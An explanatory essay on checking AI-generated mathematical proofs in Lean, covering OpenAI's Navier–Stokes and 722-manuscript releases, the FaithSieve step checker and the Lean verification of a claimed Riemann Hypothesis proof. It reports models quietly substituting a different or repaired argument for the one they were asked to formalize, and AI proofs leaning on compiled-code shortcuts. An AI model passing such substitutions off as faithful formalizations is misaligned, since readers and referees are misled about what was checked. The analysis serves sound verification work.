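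The argument protects against some mistakes much better than others. If a definition on the list matched too many groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker, and if it matched every group, the theorem would be trivial. A definition of "simple" that was too strict would also weaken the theorem, because fewer groups would have to be on the list.

The difficulty of the proof helps rule out the worst of these cases. A very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians decades would suggest that something in the statement had made it easy. But a long proof could still be of a slightly weaker theorem, such as one with an extra group on the list, and AI-generated proofs can be long even when the theorem is easy. For the sporadic groups, a reader could ask for additional theorems, such as that each definition describes exactly one group and that this group has the known number of elements.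 The Monster has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so a wrong definition is very unlikely to give the right number by chance.

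## Whether a formal proof confirms the written proof

If several kernels accept a Lean proof, the proof uses only the standard axioms, and experts agree that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, then the theorem is almost certainly true. But the paper's written proof can still be wrong, because Lean has checked only the formal proof, which may not follow the written one.

### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

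Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with school algebra. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the cubic as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it is nonnegative because both factors are.

Both steps are false. At x = 0 the cubic equals 1, but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² equals −1. And x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The right factorization is

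x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

and the theorem follows because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0 in this range.

The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorization. A reader who saw the written proof next to the Lean file would probably think that a computer had checked the written proof, including its false steps.

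Lean would have rejected a faithful translation because the translation would have contained the false factorization. If a written proof has a false step, a valid Lean version must change or omit that step.

A model can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another example, the theorem is about a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that stays the same when reflected in its main diagonal. If you multiply the matrix by itself, the diagonal entries of the result add up to at least 0. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the sum is a² + 2b² + c². The written proof changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is 0, which works because the sum doesn't depend on the coordinates. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof instead added up the squares of the original entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean didn't check the change of coordinates, which is the main idea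 of the written proof.

These substitutions result naturally from how models formalize proofs. A model writes a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. Lean checks whether the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but not whether it follows the written proof. The model can therefore take an easier route, and if the written proof contains an error, it must repair the error or prove the theorem another way.

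### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 on formalization and verification. Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the resulting paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code.

One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F of two periodic variables and an operation that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the derivatives of the result can be. To bound these derivatives up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

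The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Any such function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. Ignoring constant factors, controlling m + 4 derivatives of F means that the wave with frequency k has size at most 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies this by |k|^m, and undoing the differentiation can multiply it by another |k|, which leaves

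|k|^m × |k| / |k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³.

The sizes of all the waves must add up to a finite total. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about s grows in proportion to s, so a series with third powers behaves like 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses fourth powers instead, so it needs one more derivative.

The powers in the paper's version add up correctly, so the lemma may well be right. But the Lean theorem is weaker, so a reader has to check the lemma by hand. The weaker theorem was still enough for the formal proof, presumably because F is smooth and so always has another derivative. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in related Lean theorems.

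The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the equations must be equal. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof has to show that w is 0, and on the way it bounds a term involving the difference in pressure, for every radius R of at least 1:

| Version | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

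B measures the size of w in a region whose width depends on R, A measures how fast w changes there, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. Only the terms with B^(3/4) agree, once the paper's factor 1/R is multiplied in. The Lean version can't be turned into the paper's, because the paper limits B in terms of A but not A in terms of B. If w is 0, A and B are 0 too, so the paper's bound is 0 while Lean's is C/R². The Lean theorem is stronger in another respect, because it covers every moment in the time interval and the paper's bound covers only *almost* every moment.

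The proofs of the two bounds also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof divides the problem differently and needs only a much easier fact about these operators. Lean's acceptance of its proof is therefore no evidence that the paper applied the theorem correctly.

### What the mismatches do and don't show

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They also don't say how common such mismatches are in the rest of the paper. They think substantial mismatches are very likely in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined that proof only briefly.

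GPT-6 Astra reported each of the two mismatches after about three minutes. The researchers had mentioned their concern about the translation in their prompts, which could have encouraged the model to find fault. But the model also identified the relevant places in the paper and the code, and the researchers describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, so neither side disputes the theorem. But if there are two proofs, Lean checked a different one from the written proof, which still needs referees.

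How OpenAI describes its Lean files therefore matters. The Navier–Stokes repository describes its files as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. That is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes Lemma 8.6. OpenAI made a stronger claim about its ten earlier results when it said the model had formalized each *argument*. Lean can't confirm that, because it never receives the manuscript.

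The mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to use the main theorem. They matter a lot to someone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another proof, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative bound. They also matter to anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists, that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

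One remedy would be to write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that the new text could misdescribe the code, so someone would still have to compare the two. That is true, but the author would start from an argument known to be valid, and any errors would be in the description.

### Why a general impossibility theorem doesn't settle one case

Bastounis and colleagues base their theorem about faithful translation on the textbook that defines a number as the least n for which an equation has no solution.

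The theorem is about polynomial equations with integer coefficients in n and k other unknowns, where k is at least 9. No program can correctly determine, for every such equation, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. This holds even if the program can use a perfect solver for the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops.

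The proof uses the known fact that every program has a corresponding equation of this kind, which has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So asking whether the equation has no solution for some n amounts to asking whether the program runs forever on some input. With a perfect halting solver, one could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search would find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one, but it would never end if the program stops on every input. The theorem shows that no other method using the solver can answer the question for every program.

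A second theorem extends this to definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists". Each extra layer makes the question harder. The researchers measure difficulty by how many limits a computation has to take, one after another. The halting problem needs one limit. A computation can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on. Its answer eventually settles on the right one, although you may never know that it has. If definitions can have any number of layers, no fixed number of limits is enough for all of them. Bastounis and colleagues mean this when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

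The theorem applies to a translator that, for every text in an infinite family, must either translate the text faithfully or correctly report that it can't be translated. The theorem doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes returns "I don't know". Such a translator could still be useful if it gave a definite answer for most real papers.

It also doesn't rule out checking a particular text. In the researchers' own example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so a reader can see in one line that the textbook's number doesn't exist. Similarly, programmers can prove that a particular program stops even though no method works for all programs.

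The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. It concerns whether an object in a definition exists, but the numbers of derivatives, m + 4 and m + 5, are both written out, so anyone who finds the two passages can see that they differ. A more ordinary explanation is that the model could revise the Lean proof until it passed and didn't have to follow the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

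OpenAI's October release raises the same problem for hundreds of papers. It groups 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems.

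The share of the release that has been formalized depends on what one counts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% for main results. The other figures come from Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena. The last two percentages in the table assume one theorem per paper.

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main results with a formalization | not stated | about 42% |
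| Papers with some Lean code | not stated | around 45% |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 | 40% of 722 |
| Theorems where the code states the paper's main theorem | about 252 | 35% of 722 |

Buzzard's figures don't quite match, since 45% of 722 is about 325 papers. Some papers may have code that he didn't count as a theorem, or the figures may come from different dates. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said it would add more formalizations over time.

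For the roughly 38 papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, the code's value depends on how the theorem it proves relates to the main one. If the code proves a lemma that the main theorem relies on, the lemma is safe to use, but the written steps from the lemma to the main theorem remain unchecked. The main theorem could be false if any of those steps contains an error.

If the code instead proves only a consequence of the main theorem, it supports the theorem even less, because a false claim can have true consequences. For example, "every odd number greater than 1 is prime" is false, but it implies the true statement that 7 is prime. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection while some formalizations were still incomplete.

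The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, according to Buzzard. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

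Formalizing these papers might not have exposed the sign error. If the error made a theorem false, no valid Lean proof of that theorem could exist, and the failed attempts might have led someone to the mistake. But if the theorem was true anyway, the model could have corrected the sign in its Lean proof, as it corrected the factorization of the cubic. The paper would then have had a valid Lean proof but still contained the sign error.

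Formalization would also have helped with the two papers that depended on the faulty one. In Lean, the axiom report for a theorem shows whether anything it relies on is unfinished. Written papers have no such automatic record, so when a proof in one turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out which other papers relied on it.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. If a paper has Lean code, a corrected statement has to be compared with the code again, because code that matched the old theorem may not match the new one. A repair to the written proof may require no change to the code if the Lean proof uses a different argument.

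Some mathematicians are cautious about the papers without formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the release to turn out correct or fixable, but he told Scientific American that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the papers not verified in Lean, which make up more than half of the release. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was verified in Lean.

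Townsend's suggestion would have reduced the risk of announcing false theorems, but people would still have had to read the written proofs, which can be hard even for specialists. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, such a reader can be confident that the theorem is true and still not understand why.

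### Checking a written proof one step at a time

A proof assistant can help check a written argument if each formal statement corresponds to a particular step of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that does this for selected steps. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't confirm either step. FaithSieve therefore tries to find the first wrong step in a written proof as follows:

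1. A language model splits the proof into small steps, with instructions not to repair anything. For each step, it records what the proof has assumed so far and what it still has to show.
2. The model gives each step a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system concentrates on the earliest step that scores above 0.6 and a few steps before it.
3. The model turns each of these steps into a precise claim. When a proof splits into cases, for example, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility.
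4. A calculation program checks claims that contain only numbers. The model translates the others into Lean, and a *semantic checker*, which compares the meaning of the two versions, scores each translation for faithfulness.
5. If the translation scores high enough, a prover tries to prove the claim or, if the step looks wrong, to disprove it. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive".
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If it finds none, the model weighs all the evidence and either accepts the proof or names a risky step.

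In the wrong proof about the cubic, this method should isolate the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x. Lean can disprove it by substituting x = 0, which gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right. It doesn't matter whether a correct proof exists by another route, because the prover has to address this particular equation.

The faithfulness score combines three ratings between 0 and 1:

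score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning.

If a Lean statement keeps most of the premises (0.9) but changes much of the conclusion (0.4), the square root of their product is √0.36 = 0.6, and even a perfect rating for overall meaning can't raise the score above that. A completely different conclusion brings the score to 0. When a translation fails, the checker reports what changed, such as a missing assumption or a reversed implication, and the model tries again. The result is "inconclusive" if the translation still fails or the prover runs out of time.

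Wang and colleagues tested the system on proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. Experts had marked each proof as correct or identified its first wrong step. The table shows the share of proofs for which each version, using GPT-5.4, matched the experts exactly.

| Version | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Small steps, but no Lean or calculation checks | 73.4% |
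| The model reads the whole proof at once | 72.3% |
| Full system with a looser faithfulness test | 70.9% |
| Full system without splitting the proof into small steps | 60.9% |

The checks by Lean and the calculation program added 8 percentage points, but only when the faithfulness test was strict. A valid Lean proof of the wrong claim can make a false step look sound. With the looser test, the system did slightly worse than a model that read the proof once without formal help. That difference is only five proofs, but the looser test clearly eliminated the benefit of the formal checks.

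On 200 university-level problems, the full system matched the experts on 84.5% of proofs, compared with 75.0% for a single reading. It was right on all 40 linear algebra problems but on only 60% of the 30 convex analysis problems, and it did no better than a single reading in convex optimization.

Even on the easier question of whether a proof contains any error, the full system was wrong about 22 of the 350 olympiad proofs. Language models still choose which steps to examine and judge whether the translations are faithful. If the model doesn't flag a false step as suspicious, Lean may never check it. FaithSieve can therefore accept a proof without Lean having checked every step, so its verdict is closer to a well-informed model grader's than to a formal proof.

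The test proofs were also much easier than research papers. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote them, and its mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models. Translating a step is easier when Mathlib already defines the objects in it. Wang and colleagues leave geometry, combinatorics and university subjects with many specialized definitions to future work. A paper like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with over 100 pages of estimates, would be a far harder test.

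## The checks run on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. There was no written proof that could differ from the formal one, so the claim depended entirely on the code.

The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) adds that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage obviously". His note mentioned an English version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure many people took seriously until he explained that it was a joke.

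Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published on Xena four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answers all four in the proof's favour. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a more detailed public record of the checks, and the results below include those he had posted by 22 November.

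### Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. If s is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, then

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one way to extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1 so that it has a derivative everywhere. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

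The zeros of the zeta function determine how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. At one million, that limit is about 550.

Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, written with arrows for "if … then", is short:

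```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

So if s is a zero of the zeta function and is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then its real part is 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value there.

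A reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` means. Mathlib contains proofs that this function agrees with the series when the real part of the input is greater than 1, and that it has a derivative everywhere except at 1. Only the zeta function has both properties, so a reader can check those two theorems without studying how Mathlib constructs the function. The series alone would be a bad definition because Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0. The number 0.3 would then count as a zero, and the formal hypothesis would be false.

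The definition was also in Mathlib well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. As part of that work, they proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have hindered that proof.

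Sutherland also tested whether the new proof leads to other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. One that Maier mentions is Robin's inequality:

σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln(ln n) for every whole number n greater than 5,040.

Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when σ(n) < e^γ n log log n for every n greater than 5,040. Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, e^γ is a constant of about 1.781, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, which is below the right-hand side of about 39,880. The inequality fails at n = 5,040, where the sum is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237.

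Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to get a Lean proof of Robin's inequality, which involves no complex numbers or zeta function. Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of zeta can therefore read the inequality instead and use Robin's published theorem to deduce the Riemann Hypothesis from it.

### Does the code compile?

A kernel has no proof term to check until Lean has compiled the code and run its tactics. Compiling a library this large is hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

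Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the library without errors and got the same raw proof export, so people running checkers on different computers could be sure they were checking the same proof. Sutherland's record also confirms that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored copy with a different zeta function.

The first build did not rule out that library code had interfered with the computer or fetched something from the internet. A second build, in a sandbox with no network access, ruled out both by producing exactly the same export. Maier reports that one module compiles slightly differently each time, but this doesn't change the proof.

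### Does the code prove that statement?

Among 819,000 theorems, one could easily state something different from what its name suggests. To rule this out, community members wrote a separate file that states the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and the compare mode of con-leche, then confirmed that the library's theorem matches this statement exactly.

The library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Lean's axiom report. A text search found no `sorry`, no added axioms and no shortcuts around the kernel. The axiom report is the stronger evidence, since a program can add an axiom without the word "axiom" appearing in the text.

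### Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual front-end checks, as the false Collatz disproof did in July. Such tactics are legitimate, but they leave the kernel as the only safeguard, so running several kernels was especially important.

| Checker | What it checked | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Every module separately | Accepted |
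| lean4lean | Every module separately | Accepted (five modules first hit a computation limit and passed once Sutherland raised it) |
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | The full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | The full export | Accepted |
| Lean's official kernel | The full export | Still running |

Sources disagree about whether the run in the last row had finished. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had already checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) and Maier both report, from Sutherland's record, that this run was unfinished a day later. The kernel stages of the comparator run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also unfinished then. The official kernel had already accepted every module, and three other programs had accepted the export, so the unfinished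 runs were unlikely to change the verdict.

Con-leche and con-ron also address the worry that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided set theory is sound.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the formal statement also has to express the Riemann Hypothesis faithfully. The bugs would also have to let the same file through every program. Two kernels wrongly accepted the Collatz file, but getting a false proof past five would be far harder after a summer in which developers had been fixing soundness bugs.

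On the day of the announcement, before these results were in, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. After the checks, Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero. Some people were suspicious because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but the motive for publishing a proof doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts it.

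### Which L-functions the proof covers

The other four main theorems concern *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are series like the one for zeta but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. A simple example is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The *Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* for these functions is that all their nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2 too. Alpöge's theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function, whatever the length of its repeating pattern.

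Mathematicians often use the same name for a much broader conjecture, which includes, for example, the L-functions of elliptic curves. The proof doesn't cover those. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that with more time he expected to prove the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis too", but no formal proof backs this expectation. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, and the evidence for the other four theorems comes from Sutherland's record.

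The distinction matters for the many published results that assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved conjecture, but those that need the broader version still do. Someone has to read each paper to find out which version it uses.

### Why this case was easier than most

Other people wrote and reviewed the statement of the theorem before Alpöge had a proof, so he had no say in its wording. The statement is also only a few lines long. For a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, Buzzard's first question could have taken months to answer instead of a day.

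The problem's fame also drew volunteers, who lent their computers, and developers, who ran their own checkers on the proof. A typical manuscript from OpenAI's October release won't attract that kind of effort. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of those papers nobody had yet answered all four questions, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

New versions of the proof will need their own checks. Techno-Science reports a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which is a different proof term, so the results for the original library don't apply to it. Anyone checking it can reuse the file that states the hypothesis, and the kernels should take much less time.

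### A certified proof that nobody fully understands

For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone convinced by a proof had usually also learned why the theorem was true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean separates checking a proof from understanding why the theorem is true. Similarly, multiplying the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 proves that the number is composite but doesn't explain why it has those factors.

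In this case, mathematicians wanted the explanation most. Maynard said in a news report, reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but "we really wanted to know why it was true."

What people know about the idea comes mainly from Alpöge's note. It traces the argument back to a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. That version limits how many points a curve can have. In its simplest form, the method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every one of those points with high *multiplicity*, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity M at each of N points, then

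N × M ≤ D, so N ≤ D/M.

The higher the multiplicity, the fewer points there can be.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. According to the note, Claude's idea was to imitate it with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It proposed a chain of length √X to study the primes up to X. But Alpöge warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Although the theorem has a formal proof, Lean hasn't checked this summary of how the proof works.

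Alpöge was open about releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called that "frankly completely outrageous". Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Nestor Guillen of New York University praised him for admitting it. Conrad's complaint is reasonable if the point of publishing a proof is to explain something. But other mathematicians can already use the theorem safely, which they couldn't have done with an unchecked manuscript, however well the author understood it.

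The formal proof is much less useful to someone who wants to adapt its method to other L-functions. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers says that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him too, but he still has to do the work of understanding it. Understanding AI adds that the code is so long and rough that no one can say yet whether the proof contains ideas useful elsewhere.

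The code is a good starting point for simplifying the proof. Every proof term records which earlier theorems it uses, so a program can find the ones that the main theorem doesn't need. People can also replace a long argument with a shorter one and rerun Lean to check that the proof still works. Alpöge expects most of the material to be unnecessary, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*.

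The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explanation by 22 November. Any such text will raise the question of whether its argument is the one that Lean checked. Alpöge avoided that question by not publishing a paper.

### Credit and the Clay prize

A Lean file doesn't record who had which idea, so the division of credit rests on Alpöge's account. He says he chose the approach and guided the work from a simpler problem to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. If Alpöge's account is accurate, both contributed substantially, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it from the published code.

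On the same day, an incomplete proof appeared by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, thinks his approach is credible and has no major gaps, but Masullo says the draft isn't fit for submission. People will have to check its 940 pages by reading them, whereas the 17-million-line Lean proof had passed most of its checks within two days.

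The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but before it considers an award, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean library on a personal website doesn't meet the publication requirement.

The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still described the result as a claim on 4 December, and no journal had published a full explanation by early December. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

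## Reporting which route justified a claim

Andrew Sutherland's public record of the Riemann Hypothesis checks listed each checker, what it had checked and whether it had finished. On 22 November, it showed that the official kernel was still working through the full export, which readers could not have learned from the word "verified" alone. Most theorems won't attract a volunteer like Sutherland, so whoever publishes a claim has to supply the record.

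### Why "verified" isn't enough

Whether a proof counts as verified depends on which check is used. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, reports on AI coding agents that wrote Lean proofs for benchmark problems. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 234 solutions that compiled without a `sorry`, but only 203 of them passed SafeVerify, a forerunner of comparator that does much the same job.

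Most of the failures used `native_decide`, so they relied on compiled code as well as the kernel. Some of these uses were harmless, such as confirming that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another, the model had to count certain pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} and left the whole count over 1,048,576 possible pairs to compiled code. Only a reader who trusts Lean's compiler could accept that proof. Authors don't always know that their proofs rely on the compiler. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to solve several open problems, mentions in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Jason Rute started in December 2025, that he had unknowingly posted proofs with `native_decide`.

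The word "verified" also doesn't specify what was proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a formal proof, points out that a user can define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 and give it a name. Lean accepts the definition, but this doesn't prove the statement. Shortly before the solutions to First Proof's first problems came out, Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" produced by AI without an expert's supervision can be worthless, because the proof may use extra axioms or a subtle error in the statement may let the model prove it on a technicality. He considers the second risk greater when AI also wrote the statement.

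### A record for three claims

A useful record gives the exact statement checked, the route, the tool and its version, the axioms or assumptions, the person who confirmed what the statement means, and whatever remains unchecked. The table below uses invented details to illustrate records for three claims about the polynomial n² + n + 41.

| | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
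| Claim | At least one value of n² + n + 41 is not prime | n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 | n² + n + 41 is prime for infinitely many n |
| Exact statement checked | `∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)` | For each n from 0 to 39, no whole number from 2 up to the square root of n² + n + 41 divides it | None |
| Route | Formal proof | Validator | Model assertion |
| Tool and version | Lean 4.34.0 and a named version of nanoda, run by comparator, with a named version of Mathlib | `check_primes.py`, version 2, run in Python 3.14 | None (model M wrote the text on 3 November 2026) |
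| Axioms or assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms at most | The script, Python and the computer worked correctly | Unknown |
| Who confirmed the meaning | A. Reader, who knows Lean | A. Reader, who read the script | Nobody |
| Still unchecked | The written proof published with the code | Every n above 39 | The whole nine-page argument, including its report of a computer test |

The third claim is probably true, since mathematicians have long conjectured it, and the model's argument for it may be right. But nobody has checked the argument, so the record would be the same if the argument were wrong.

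Version numbers matter because Lean has a new release every month and, according to the Lean community, little guarantee of backward compatibility, so a file that compiles today may fail next year. The guide therefore calls for a complete project, whose files fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and not just a block of code. If someone finds a soundness bug, version numbers also let anyone with a collection of records identify the proofs that only a faulty version has checked.

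The portion of the project that a tool covered is also worth recording. According to SafeVerify's documentation, quoted on Lean's package index, Reservoir, the tool rechecks only the contents of the submitted file, not the files it imports. For a proof spread over many files, a pass from SafeVerify alone would leave most of the lemmas without a second check.

The record names the person who confirmed that the formal statement matches the original, because reviewers make mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of problems in Lean, where people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. An audit of 100 statements from one release still found at least 14 that weren't faithful to their sources. Seven differed in minor ways, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. A proof of one of those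 three could have been correctly labeled "formal proof" without establishing the original statement. If the record gives a name and a date, a later reader can ask which formal statement and which source the reviewer compared.

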